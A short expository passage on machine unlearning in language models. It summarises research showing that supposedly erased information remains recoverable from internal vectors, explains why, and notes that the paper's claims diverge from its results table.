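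Information can also remain in a model that no longer expresses it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors that a model computes while producing its output. After applying several standard unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE-News and WMDP, they could still recover a substantial amount of the supposedly removed information from these vectors, even in models whose outputs revealed almost nothing.

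They also explain how this is possible. The last layer converts an internal vector into logits, and a change in the vector that raises every logit equally has no effect after the softmax. Training can therefore stop a piece of information from affecting the output without erasing it. Their training method, PARS, penalizes recoverable information directly. They claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table shows leakage of 13.0% on ordinary questions and 73.7% at k = 64, compared with 18.6% and 75.9% for NPO.

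Whether hidden information counts as a failure depends on the goal. It does for private data, and for dangerous knowledge in a model that other people can download and retrain. For the chatbot that recommended mixing bleach and ammonia, erasing the information would be a mistake, because without it, the chatbot couldn't warn users that the mixture is toxic.
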